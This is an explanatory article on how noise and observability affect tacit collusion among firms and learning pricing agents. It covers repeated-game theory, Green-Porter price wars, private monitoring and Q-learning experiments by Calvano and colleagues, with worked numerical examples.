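# How noise and observability affect cooperation and collusion among learning agents

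## The repeated game, the learners and the kinds of noise

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again and can respond to what happened earlier. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, without a contract or outside authority, even for players who would each do better by defecting if they met only once. Economists have studied this mainly in markets, where the players are firms and cooperation means high prices. Many firms now leave pricing to software that learns from its own results, which also raises the question of when learning agents settle on cooperation, and how that depends on what they can observe of one another and how noisy that information is.

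Whether cooperation is welcome depends on the setting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a taxonomy of how groups of AI systems can fail, treats a lack of cooperation as the failure in most cases. It calls the failure miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to act together, and conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In a market, cooperation among sellers is itself the failure because it comes at buyers' expense, and it is called collusion.

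US law has long dealt with collusion by forbidding secret agreements, such as the deal between two merchants in a tavern that opens Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). In tacit collusion, mutual expectation of reward and punishment keeps prices high without any agreement or communication. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) quotes a similar description from the OECD, in which each participant independently chooses its own most profitable strategy, knowing that all the participants' profits depend on one another.

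### Two firms and a dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

A market with two sellers can have the same structure. Suppose two firms make an identical product at no cost. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 300 minus their total output. These numbers come from *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), where 300 is the average level of a fluctuating demand. If its rival produces *q*, a firm earns most by producing half of 300 − *q*. Both firms do this only when each produces 100, which makes the price 100 and earns each firm 10,000. This is the static Nash equilibrium, in which each firm does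 the best it can in a single period given what the other does. It serves as the competitive benchmark, although the price is still well above the cost of zero.

A single owner of both firms would produce only 150 in total and sell at a price of 150. Each firm would produce 75 and earn a profit of 11,250. The restriction raises the firms' combined profit by 2,500. Buyers lose 8,750 in surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

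If each firm can choose only between 75 and 100, the profits form a prisoner's dilemma (firm A's profit comes first in each cell):

| | B produces 75 | B produces 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **A produces 75** | 11,250 / 11,250 | 9,375 / 12,500 |
| **A produces 100** | 12,500 / 9,375 | 10,000 / 10,000 |

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) calls the two actions a high price and a low price, and rescales the payoffs to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the table's payoff is 0.6 for mutual collusion and 0.2 for mutual competition.

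To compare markets of different sizes, researchers use the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^C}{\pi^M - \pi^C},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^C$ the profit at the competitive benchmark and $\pi^M$ the profit per firm at the joint monopoly level. It is 0 under competition and 1 (or 100%) under full collusion, and it turns negative if the firms produce so much that they earn less than 10,000. It is easy to misread as a percentage rise in profit. In the example a profit gain of 80% means average profits of 11,000, which is only 10% above the competitive level.

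### Why repetition can sustain collusion

If the firms met only once, they would not keep to the collusive outputs. A firm that expects its rival to produce 75 earns the most by producing 112.5. The price then falls to 112.5, and the firm earns 12,656 instead of 11,250, while its rival earns 8,438.

Now let the firms meet indefinitely, and let each follow a simple rule: produce 75 as long as both have always done so, and 100 for ever after any departure. Cheating then brings an extra 1,406 once and costs 1,250 in every later period. Which weighs more depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping to 75 is at least as good as the best deviation when

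$$\frac{11{,}250}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 12{,}656 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,10{,}000,$$

which works out to δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* derives the same threshold for this market with demand scaled to 1. The threat is credible because 100 is the best answer to a rival that also produces 100, so neither firm could gain by backing out of the punishment. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the general result, one of a family that game theorists call folk theorems: sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes that are better for all of them than the one-shot equilibrium.

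The figure of 0.53 is specific to this punishment and this target. MIT OpenCourseWare also works through a harsher scheme, in which both firms flood the market with 112.5 each for one period after a deviation and then produce 100 for ever. If either firm fails to flood the market when required, the punishment starts again. This scheme sustains full collusion at discount factors of about 0.39 and above.

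Firms too impatient for full collusion can still collude partially. With permanent reversion to 100 and a discount factor of 0.3, they can hold output at about 86 each, which yields a profit gain of 80%. Collusion therefore weakens gradually as the discount factor falls below 0.53. The threshold also depends on the number of firms. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a textbook chapter on implicit cartels, shows that the discount factor needed for full collusion under permanent reversion rises towards 1 as firms are added. In the example, it is 0.57 with three firms and 0.75 with ten.

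This argument assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that every firm sees exactly what every other firm did, so a firm that cheats faces certain and immediate punishment. It also shows only that collusion is possible. Producing 100 in every period is another equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever the discount factor, and the theory does not predict which of the two a pair of learning algorithms will reach.

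Researchers also disagree about what "collusion" means. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, argue that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because the algorithms may simply have failed to notice a profitable price cut. Their definition requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes price cuts unprofitable. They add that the distinction matters in practice because firms would soon drop software that optimises badly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word for any price above the competitive level, and cites the argument that such prices harm consumers however the algorithms arrived at them. Both points seem right to most people who work on this, but the mechanism matters when choosing an intervention, since a measure that makes punishment impossible may do nothing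 about high prices that never depended on it. High prices among learners that have not learned to punish are better described as seemingly collusive.

### Three kinds of learning agent

**Bandit learners** are the simplest. The name comes from a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best. In the market, each possible output is a machine. The agent records the average profit from each output and mostly picks the one with the highest average. If it has produced 75 four times, and its rival also produced 75 in three of those periods but 100 in the other, the agent's estimate for 75 is 10,781. It has no record of why one period went badly, and the bandits that Douglas and colleagues study have no information that a rival exists.

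Any such agent must also explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn about them. An epsilon-greedy agent picks an action at random in a small, fixed share of periods. An explore-then-commit agent experiments for a set time and then keeps choosing the action that did best. Standard upper-confidence-bound algorithms explore without randomness. They add a bonus to the estimated value of any action they have rarely tried and choose the action with the highest total.

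**Q-learning** adds a memory and a concern for the future. Before acting, the agent observes a state *s*, for instance the outputs of both firms in the last period. It keeps a table with one entry Q(*s*, *a*) for every combination of state and action, and each entry estimates the total discounted profit from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each period the agent revises a single entry:

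$$Q_{t+1}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi_t + \delta \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the state the agent has now reached, and the maximum is the highest value in the current table for any action in $s'$. The bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the profit plus the discounted value of the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate.

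Suppose that α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, that both firms produced 75 last period, and that the agent's entry for producing 75 again is 210,000. Both firms produce 75 again, so the agent earns 11,250 and returns to the same state, where the highest entry is still 210,000. The bracket is 11,250 + 0.95 × 210,000 = 210,750, and the new entry is 210,112.5. Permanent collusion is worth 225,000, so the entry is still almost 15,000 too low. Q-learning is slow because each period changes only one entry, and by a small amount, while the table has 3,375 entries when each firm has 15 possible outputs and the memory is one period.

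The agents of Calvano and colleagues explore at a declining rate. In period *t*, an agent acts at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. The researchers often use β = 0.000004, which makes the probability of acting at random about 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. Under suitable conditions, a single Q-learner in a fixed environment will find the best policy, but this is not guaranteed when two Q-learners play each other, because each one's environment contains another agent whose behaviour keeps changing.

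**Prompted language-model agents** need no long training period in the market, because the model is already trained on a vast body of text. However, a language model cannot be read entry by entry as a Q-table can. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a general-purpose model set a firm's price and told it in ordinary words to maximise long-run profit. After each period the agent observes all the prices and the demand for its own product, but it does not receive the demand function. The instructions do not mention that its competitor is a computer, or suggest that it should retaliate or avoid price wars.

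### Four things that "noise" can mean

Suppose demand in the example varies, so that the price is either 290 or 310 minus total output, with equal chances. A firm that produced 75 and sees a price of 140 can't tell whether its rival also produced 75 and demand was low, or the rival produced 95 and demand was high. The price is a *noisy signal of the rival's action*, a situation economists call imperfect monitoring. If a firm treats 140 as proof of cheating when nobody cheated, it has reacted to a false alarm, and the price war that follows hurts both firms. Monitoring here is public because both firms see the same price. Under private monitoring, each firm sees its own signal, so one may have grounds for suspicion that the other doesn't know about. Kosenok (2005) analyses a duopoly of this kind in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*.

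The same swings in demand also produce *payoff noise*, random variation in the profit that an agent observes after its own action. When both firms produce 75, each earns 10,500 in a bad period and 12,000 in a good one. This variation makes it harder for an agent to compare its own options, even if it is a bandit learner that ignores its rivals. Against a rival producing 75, an output of 100 earns 1,250 more on average than an output of 75, while the swings in demand move profit by 750 either way at an output of 75 and by 1,000 at an output of 100. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the profit differences that an agent is trying to detect relative to the size of the payoff noise that hides them.

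*Errors in acting or perceiving* can occur even when the market itself has no randomness. An agent may intend to produce 75 but produce 100 (an execution error), or produce 75 while its rival reads 100 (a perception error). Under perfect monitoring, both agents agree on what happened after an execution error, but a perception error leaves them with different histories, and each may believe the other deviated first.

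*Randomness in exploration* is noise that the agents generate on purpose. To its rival, a Q-learner that tries an output of 100 as an experiment looks exactly like one that is cheating. Calvano and colleagues point out that one agent's experiments make it harder for the other to learn, so more exploration is not always better, even ignoring its immediate cost. If the exploration rate declines over time, this noise fades, whereas demand keeps fluctuating.

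### What an agent may or may not observe

*Rivals' actions* matter most for punishment, because an agent cannot respond to a deviation it has no sign of. *Rivals' profits* can provide the same information. If a firm knows that the price was 140, that its rival has no costs and that the rival earned 13,300, it can work out that the rival's output was 95. If it does not know the rival's costs, it cannot work this out, so it may see how well the rival is doing without knowing what it did.

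Knowing *current demand* can both help and hinder collusion. A firm that learns the level of demand after choosing its output can work out its rival's output from the price, which removes the monitoring problem. A firm that learns it beforehand, as the agents in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) do, can also choose to cheat when demand is high and cheating is most profitable.

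With counterfactual feedback, an agent also learns the payoffs of actions it did not take. If a firm and its rival each produce 75, the firm sees a profit of 11,250. With counterfactual feedback, it would also see that producing 100 would have earned it 12,500. Bichler and colleagues think real pricing agents are best modelled with bandit feedback, where an agent learns only the profit from the price it set. The type of feedback directly affects the learning rule. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) contrasts asynchronous updating, which revises only the value of the action just played, with synchronous updating, which revises the values of all actions at once.

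A Q-learner can respond only to the information in its state variable, which the designer chooses. An agent with no state variable cannot punish a competitor, even if its database contains every competitor's price. In the work of Calvano and colleagues on quantity-setting firms, the state is the pair of past outputs under perfect monitoring and the past price alone under imperfect monitoring.

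## How noisy signals weaken the threat of punishment

In the two-firm example, a firm that produces more than 75 faces certain punishment because its rival sees the extra output at once. Sellers in real markets usually see much less. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that sellers want to collude and asked what stops them. A seller that can secretly cut its price earns more by doing so than by keeping to the agreement, so collusion depends on how well the others can detect secret cuts. If detection is slow or patchy, sellers have to keep prices close to the competitive level, where cheating gains little, or collude only in the parts of the market they can police.

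If there is a 1% chance that some rival hears of any one secret discount, a seller who gives the discount to 100 customers has a 63% chance of exposure, and one who gives it to 1,000 is almost certain to be exposed. Stigler concluded that collusion will often hold against small buyers even while large ones get discounts. Collusion should also work well against governments that open sealed bids in public, since every seller then learns who offered what.

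Usually nobody reports a discount, so sellers have to infer it from the customers they lose, but customers also leave for other reasons. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the seller to a gambler who suspects a die is loaded. Losing 20 of 50 rounds when the expected number is 15 may be bad luck, but losing at the same rate over 1,000 rounds almost certainly isn't. Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could take before being detected this way. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and a 90% chance that a buyer returns to its usual seller, the price-cutter can add about 5% to its sales at the expense of each rival, or roughly 50% in all. If the nine rivals pool their records, the limit on its total gain drops to about 29%.

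### Price wars without cheating

Stigler did not work out what sellers do once they suspect a rival has cut its price, and in his account some sellers do cheat. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, described a market in which price wars break out even though nobody cheats.

Each firm in their model knows its own output but not its rivals'. Demand fluctuates and nobody observes it directly, so the market price is the only thing all the firms see. They set a trigger price in advance. While the market price stays at or above the trigger, each firm produces its collusive output. When the price falls below the trigger, the firms switch to the competitive output for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime, and then go back to colluding.

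Suppose demand in the example follows a bell curve centered on 300, with a standard deviation of about 29, and the trigger price is 112.5. For now, a firm can either keep to an output of 75 or cheat in full by producing 112.5. If both firms keep to 75, the price averages 150, but weak demand causes a false alarm in one period out of ten by pushing the price below the trigger. If one firm cheats, the price averages 112.5 and falls below the trigger half the time.

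When the threat of a price war is strong enough, neither firm cheats, and each can work out that the other has no reason to. Both therefore know that a price below 112.5 means weak demand. They start the war anyway, because otherwise they would have a reason to cheat. If the firms forgave every low price because their rival had never cheated, each would know that it could produce 112.5, gain the extra 1,406 and leave the other to blame demand, so both would cheat. The war itself is credible for the same reason as the permanent punishment under perfect monitoring.

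In Green and Porter's model, price wars sustain collusion. Economists had previously read sudden price wars as a sign that a cartel was falling apart, and some argued that governments need not intervene because collusion was already breaking down on its own. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly price data, where in any normal week the price has a 2.5% chance of falling low enough to trigger a war, and each war lasts ten weeks. This industry has about one war a year and colludes the rest of the time.

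The model requires a stable industry, a single uniform product and a signal that every firm sees. Because the firms choose only quantities, they cannot punish one suspect without punishing everyone. Green and Porter also doubted that firms would arrive at such a scheme without talking, since the firms have to coordinate on a trigger price and on how long a price war lasts. They thought a tacit scheme was logically possible but found it more natural to assume an explicit agreement.

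### How good does detection have to be?

Two kinds of error are at work here, missed cheating and false alarms, and they do different damage. Take missed cheating first. Suppose that a bad signal never appears unless somebody has cheated, that cheating produces one with probability *r*, and that punishment is permanent. Cheating once adds *G* to this period's profit. With probability *r* it also costs *L* in every later period, which is worth δ*L*/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay as long as

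$$G \le r\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{G}{G+rL}.$$

In the example, *G* is 1,406 and *L* is 1,250. With certain detection, the formula gives the familiar threshold of 0.53. The threshold rises to 0.69 if a firm catches its rival half the time, and to 0.92 if it catches its rival one time in ten. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to predict how language-model sellers with unequal access to data will behave.

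Patient firms can sustain collusion even when detection is very poor. At a discount factor of 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues use in this market, a 6% chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating. If the firms are patient enough, poor detection doesn't reduce their profits, because nobody cheats, no bad signal ever appears, and both keep earning 11,250 forever.

### The cost of false alarms

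Now let a bad signal also appear with probability *f* when nobody has cheated. Write *V* for the value of being in a collusive relationship, over and above what the firm would earn from permanent competition. A colluding firm gains *L* this period, and with probability 1 − *f* the relationship survives into the next:

$$V = L + \delta(1-f)V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{L}{1-\delta(1-f)}.$$

Cheating raises the chance of a war only from *f* to *r*, so the condition for stable collusion becomes δ(*r* − *f*)*V* ≥ *G*. With *r* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, the discount factor has to be at least 0.80, compared with 0.69 without false alarms.

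At 0.95 the firms easily meet this condition, since cheating brings in 1,406 and costs an expected 3,276 in future profit. But *V* is only 8,621, compared with 25,000 under perfect monitoring. The firms keep about 34% of the gain from collusion because a spell of weak demand triggers the rule after ten periods on average and ends the collusion permanently, even though no firm has cheated.

The threat in this calculation is more than twice as large as it needs to be, so the firms lose more than necessary whenever a bad signal triggers a war even though no firm has cheated. If each war instead lasts *k* periods, a bad signal costs the firms only part of *V*, because they start colluding again afterwards. In the example, a war of four periods is slightly too short to deter cheating, which then has an expected cost of 1,303. Five periods raise that cost to 1,503, which is enough. The firms then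 keep about 70% of the gain, although they spend a third of all periods at war.

There is a limit to what shortening the wars can achieve. If the firms could set the punishment so that it only just deters cheating, the expected loss δ(*r* − *f*) × (cost of a war) would equal *G*. The loss from false alarms, δ*f* × (cost of a war), would then be

$$\frac{G}{r/f-1}$$

per period. Here that is 352 out of a possible 1,250, so the firms can never keep more than 72% of the gain with this signal and this target. (A five-period war falls a little short of that because wars last a whole number of periods.)

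The discount factor no longer appears in this expression. Patience makes a strong threat possible, but beyond that point it does not reduce the loss from false alarms. That loss depends on the ratio *r*/*f*, which is how much more likely a bad signal is after cheating than without it. Radner, Myerson and Maskin found the same obstacle in 1986 in a partnership whose projects can only succeed or fail. However patient the partners were, their best equilibrium stayed a fixed distance short of full cooperation.

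This example makes collusion look easier to sustain than it is, because a real firm can also cheat a little. Ten extra units earn it 650 and raise the chance of a price below 112.5 only from 10% to 17%. Even permanent punishment then costs the firm an expected 600 or so, so the small cheat pays. Green and Porter therefore require that the profit from one more unit of output exactly balance the expected loss from the added risk of a price war. Porter showed in a companion paper that under the firms' best trigger scheme, they usually produce more than the monopoly output. This lowers their profit in normal times but weakens the temptation to cheat, which allows price wars to be rarer and shorter.

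### Harsher punishments and better signals

Green and Porter assumed that firms at war produce the competitive output. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, dropped that assumption and looked for the best symmetric scheme. They found that it can use just two quantities, a low one during collusion and a high one, above the competitive output, during a war. Firms need to know only which regime they are in and whether the last price fell in the range that triggers a switch. The war also has no fixed length. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, explain that very low prices during the war make a return to collusion more likely, which gives each firm a reason to produce the high quantity.

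Firms facing false alarms still want the harshest punishment available. Pearce explained in a 1992 survey, quoted in the blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), that a milder punishment has to apply to a wider range of prices to deter cheating, and a wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

The example shows this, again with firms that either keep to 75 or cheat in full. If the firms lower the trigger price from 112.5 to 82, the price falls that low 1% of the time when no firm cheats, instead of 10%, and about 15% of the time when one does. The firms now miss most cheating, so a war has to last 13 periods to deter it. But *r*/*f* rises from 5 to about 15, and the firms keep about 92% of the gain instead of 70%. Rare, long wars after extreme prices are better for them than frequent, short ones. How far they can lower the trigger price depends on how much punishment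 they can threaten, so it helps if they can threaten something worse than competition.

In 1990 the same three economists extended their method from symmetric cartels to repeated games in general. They treat each period as a one-off game in which a player's payoff is the profit earned now plus a promised future payoff that depends on the signal. An outcome can be part of an equilibrium if no player wants to deviate given those promises, and if the promised payoffs are themselves equilibrium payoffs. This avoids searching through every possible strategy.

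Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, used this approach to compare signals. He proved that if one public signal is a garbled (randomly distorted) copy of another, the players can sustain at least as much with the original as with the copy. The effect can be large. Suppose the firms rely on a report that misstates the signal in the example one time in ten, whether the signal is good or bad. The chance of a bad report after cheating stays at 50%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 18%. The largest share of the gain that the firms can keep falls from 72% to 37%.

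Kandori compares only signals of what the players have already done. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) show in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* that a cartel can be better off without information that also helps a firm time its cheating.

### Why faster moves can destroy collusion

When firms see each other's actions perfectly, they can collude more easily if they can act more often. If firms can change their output every day rather than every year, a firm that cheats has only one day to profit before its rival reacts. In the formulas, a shorter period pushes the discount factor towards 1.

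Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that this reasoning fails under imperfect monitoring. They separated three changes that are equivalent when monitoring is perfect: a lower interest rate, a shorter period between moves, and a shorter delay before the players receive information. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but once the rate is low, the other two changes hurt it because the players have less information each time they decide whether to punish.

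Sannikov and Skrzypacz found a case in which noise removes the threat of punishment entirely. Their market is the one in the example with demand scaled to 1, and the noise in the average price grows as the period gets shorter. In their numerical illustration, the interest rate is 10% a year. Over a full year, a firm that cheats in full moves the average price by about four standard deviations of the noise, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch it 97% of the time. Over a hundredth of a year, it moves the average by only 0.4 standard deviations, and the same test catches it less than 3% of the time. False alarms also rise from once a century to once a year, because the test is run 100 times as often.

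Shortening the period reduces the gain from cheating in proportion to the period's length, but the rate of false alarms that firms must accept to deter cheating falls only roughly with the square root of that length. If a very short period is cut to a quarter of its length, the chance of a false alarm per period only halves. There are four times as many periods, so price wars start about twice as often. As the period approaches zero, the losses from price wars cancel the entire gain from collusion. Sannikov and Skrzypacz calculate that firms moving 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5% more than the competitive profit, compared with 12.5% more under full collusion.

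Judging one another on average prices over a longer period, say a quarter, would filter out some of the noise, but firms that still adjust output frequently can exploit the average because they see prices during the quarter. If prices are high in the first weeks, the average is safe and a firm can cheat for the rest of the quarter. If they are low, the firm may cut output to raise the average, but it expects its rival to do the same, so it has less reason to restrain its output in the first place.

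The impossibility result assumes that the firms sell an identical product, that information arrives as a continuous noisy flow, and that the firms can react to it quickly. Because the product is identical, the price depends only on total output and doesn't show who cheated. Under these conditions, even side payments between the firms don't help if there is a limit on how much money they can destroy as a punishment, because a payment that rewards one firm for a low price tempts that firm to cause it.

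Collusion can become possible again under different assumptions. If information arrives as sudden events that are more likely after cheating, such as a customer revealing a rival's secret offer, then an event is equally strong evidence of cheating however short the periods are, and Pearce and colleagues found that some cooperation survives. If the events are instead signs of good behaviour, the players have to punish their absence, but absence is normal in a very short period, so cooperation fails. Sannikov and Skrzypacz add that delayed price data or an independent industry survey at fixed intervals can help firms collude, because the firms then judge a larger batch of information at once.

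A discount factor near 1 can describe a market with patient firms or one where firms move rapidly. Calvano and colleagues hold the noise per period fixed, which fits the market with patient firms. They also suggest that their algorithms' slow learning may matter less in currency markets, where a period can last a fraction of a second. Such short periods would reduce the learning time, but each would also carry much less information about what a rival is doing, so the theory gives reason to doubt that collusion would be as easy to sustain there.

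### When each firm sees a different signal

In Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same price, so they always agree on whether a price war has begun. Sellers in Stigler's model each see only their own sales. This private monitoring undermines punishment even if each seller's signal is fairly accurate.

Suppose each of the two firms receives its own independent signal, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. In 18% of periods exactly one firm gets a false alarm, and in 1% both do. A firm that sees a bad signal after the first period still believes that its rival colluded, as it expected, and that there is a 90% chance the rival saw a good signal and will go on producing 75. It would believe the same after a good signal. Yet the trigger strategy requires it to collude after a good signal and start a war after a bad one. Since its beliefs about its rival are the same in both cases, it can't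 strictly prefer collusion in one and war in the other. If colluding is worthwhile after a good signal, it is also worthwhile after a bad one, so the firm doesn't punish, and the threat of war no longer deters cheating.

Correlated signals ease the problem, because a firm that sees a bad signal then has reason to think its rival saw one too. Some more elaborate strategies also keep players exactly indifferent between punishing and not punishing, or have them randomise. But Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, derived a general limit on what players can achieve without talking. The limit comes from a single-round game in which a go-between draws a combination of actions from a known lottery and tells each player its part. The lottery must be such that no player would gain more than a small amount ε by ignoring the go-between and fixing its own action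 in advance. Players in the repeated game can't do better than they could with some lottery of this kind. For a given discount factor, ε shrinks as signals become less sensitive to cheating, so with poor enough private monitoring, repetition adds almost nothing to what a one-off game allows.

Communication can help firms get round this limit. According to Penn State's *Collaborative research communication cartels and collusion*, firms in markets with highly variable demand can sustain high prices if they exchange sales figures, even unverifiable ones, but fail to collude if they cannot communicate. Awaya and Krishna explain why it is hard for a firm to hide its cheating by lying about its sales. The firms' sales rise and fall together when they charge the same price, but become less closely related when one secretly undercuts the other, so the cheat can no longer tell from its own sales what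 its rival's are.

Suppose each firm reports "high" or "low" sales, and honest reports match 95% of the time, but after a secret price cut the reports match only half the time, whatever the cheating firm says. A mismatch is then a signal with *r* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, and it is public because both firms hear both reports. With *G* and *L* as before, the firms can keep up to 87% of the gain from collusion. Neither firm could have learned much from its own sales alone. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Awaya, 2021) gives a similar example in which long-run cooperation requires such communication.

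Many real cartels exchange self-reported sales figures to check that every member is keeping to an agreed market share (Spector, 2020, *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*). Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe a cartel of companies making lysine, an amino acid, that first tried to hold a target price. This failed because one company was overproducing and the others could not tell from the price which one it was. The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's sales every month, and companies that had sold more than their allotment had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly figures identified the company that was cheating and averaged out much of the noise.

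Antitrust authorities usually object when firms exchange individual sales or prices but allow them to share aggregate figures through a third party. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, trace this to the view that collusion is difficult if nobody can tell which firm cut its price. Green and Porter's model is a reason for caution about that view, because its firms can collude using a trigger strategy based only on the market price, which is itself an aggregate that identifies no one. This works as long as the firms do not react too fast and can bear occasional price wars.

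## Learning to punish through a noisy market price

Green and Porter doubted that firms would arrive at a price-war scheme without talking. Two learning algorithms have an even harder task, since they cannot talk and start with no information about demand or each other. In their 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learners can learn to punish when each sees the other's past prices. Their agents reached a profit gain of about 85%, and responded to a price cut by charging low prices for a limited time and then gradually raising them again. The researchers' next study, published in 2021, used the market from the two-firm example. Its agents could not observe each other and saw only last period's market price.

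### Two Q-learners and one price

Each agent chooses one of 15 outputs, from 70 to 105 in steps of 2.5. Demand is again either 290 or 310, independent of its level in the previous period. The price can take 37 values between 80 and 170, so each Q-table has 555 entries. The discount factor and the learning rate are again 0.95 and 0.15. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and ended each one when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

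These shocks are modest and leave many deviations visible. A firm that produced 75 and sees a price of 120 can infer that its rival produced 95, because under high demand the rival would have had to produce 115, which is not one of the 15 options. By the researchers' measure, roughly a third of the possible prices leave the rival's output in doubt. The agents have less information than this suggests, because their tables are indexed by price alone and do not record an agent's own last output. After a price of 120, an agent consults the same entries whether its rival overproduced or it did so itself as an experiment.

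The agents learned to restrict output anyway. Their output fell below the competitive level of 100 early on and kept falling, and their average profit gain was 76% once learning had settled.

### Ending a price war without a clock

Low output alone doesn't show that the agents had learned to punish, and it isn't obvious how they could have. Suppose both followed a simple trigger rule, producing 80 after a price of 120 or more and 100 after any lower price. Once a price war began, both would produce 100, and the price would be 90 or 110. Since either price is below 120, they would produce 100 again, and the war would never end. Green and Porter's firms end a price war by counting periods, which an agent that remembers only one price can't do.

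The agents of Calvano and colleagues got round the problem by varying the severity of the punishment. On average, their output rises smoothly as last period's price falls. Here is an invented rule with that shape. Each firm produces 85 after a price of 130, and adds 0.4 units for every unit by which the price fell short of 130. Hold demand at 300, and let firm B cheat once by producing 105:

| Period | A's output | B's output | Price |
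|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85 | 85 | 130 |
| B cheats | 85 | 105 | 110 |
| 1 period later | 93 | 93 | 114 |
| 2 periods later | 91.4 | 91.4 | 117.2 |
| 3 periods later | 90.1 | 90.1 | 119.8 |
| 10 periods later | 86.1 | 86.1 | 127.9 |

The price starts to recover at once, and each recovery leads to a milder punishment, so the price war gradually ends. B gains 500 in the period when it cheats, then loses 448 in the next period and 338 in the one after, which is more than it gained by cheating.

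A price war ends only if each firm adds less than half a unit of output for every unit the price has fallen. If each added exactly half, their combined extra output would reproduce the same low price every period, and the war would never end. The agents' average learned rule stays below this threshold over the relevant range of prices.

Under the same rule, firms also punish each other for bad luck. If both firms produce 85 and demand is 290, the price is 120 and each produces 89 in the next period, although nobody has cheated. As in Green and Porter's model, the firms cannot deter cheating without some false alarms.

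To check whether the agents punished deviations, the researchers forced one agent to expand its output for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies with demand held fixed. The other agent expanded its output too, and both outputs gradually returned to their earlier levels. The punishment was harsher when demand was low throughout. The researchers argue that when demand has been high, a fall in price could just as well come from a drop in demand, but when demand is already low, a drop in demand can't explain it.

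Strategies differed a good deal from session to session, and the smooth rule appears only in the average over all 1,000 sessions. Averaging many step-shaped rules with different thresholds would also produce a smooth curve. The evidence that low prices lead to higher output is therefore stronger than the evidence that a typical agent follows a gently sloping rule.

### How much profit the noise removes

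Calvano and colleagues ran the same market with and without shocks, and with agents that saw either both past outputs or the past price alone. The average profit gains were:

| | No demand shocks | Demand of 290 or 310 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents see both outputs** | 84.16% | 79.72% |
| **Agents see only the price** | 89.60% | 76.25% |

Agents that see both outputs lose 4.44 points when there are shocks, while agents that see only the price lose 13.35 points. The shocks make payoffs noisy for both groups, but they obscure the rival's output only for agents that rely on the price. The researchers therefore attribute the difference, 8.91 points, to imperfect monitoring.

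A regulator who hid outputs from such agents would achieve less than that. In a market where demand already fluctuates, the relevant change is from 79.72% to 76.25%, about 3.5 points. The other 5.4 points come from the left-hand column, where agents did better when they saw less. The researchers suggest this may be because random exploration visits each entry of a smaller table more often, and because simpler strategies may be easier to coordinate on.

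Larger demand shocks reduce collusion more. In a second experiment, the agents had 27 outputs to choose from, between 60 and 125, and demand took one of five equally likely values from 250 to 350. The profit gain was 71.93% for agents that saw only the price and 84.42% for agents that saw both outputs, a gap of 12.5 points. The difference-in-differences calculation now gives 17.9 points (the researchers say about 17), but that figure is uncertain because its no-shock values match those of the 15-output market to the second decimal, in both the 2020 and 2021 versions of the paper. The researchers probably reused those values instead of running the larger market without shocks. The 12.5-point gap doesn't depend on them.

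The persistence of demand shocks matters as well as their size. When Calvano and colleagues gave demand a correlation of 0.9 from one period to the next, the profit gain of the agents that saw only the price rose to 86.7%. With two demand levels, this correlation means demand changes about once in 20 periods. The gain probably rose because a sudden fall in price then usually signals extra output. They consider 0.9 a rather low figure for markets where software can change its decisions very often. If they are right, their main experiment, which uses independent shocks, makes monitoring harder than it is in many such markets.

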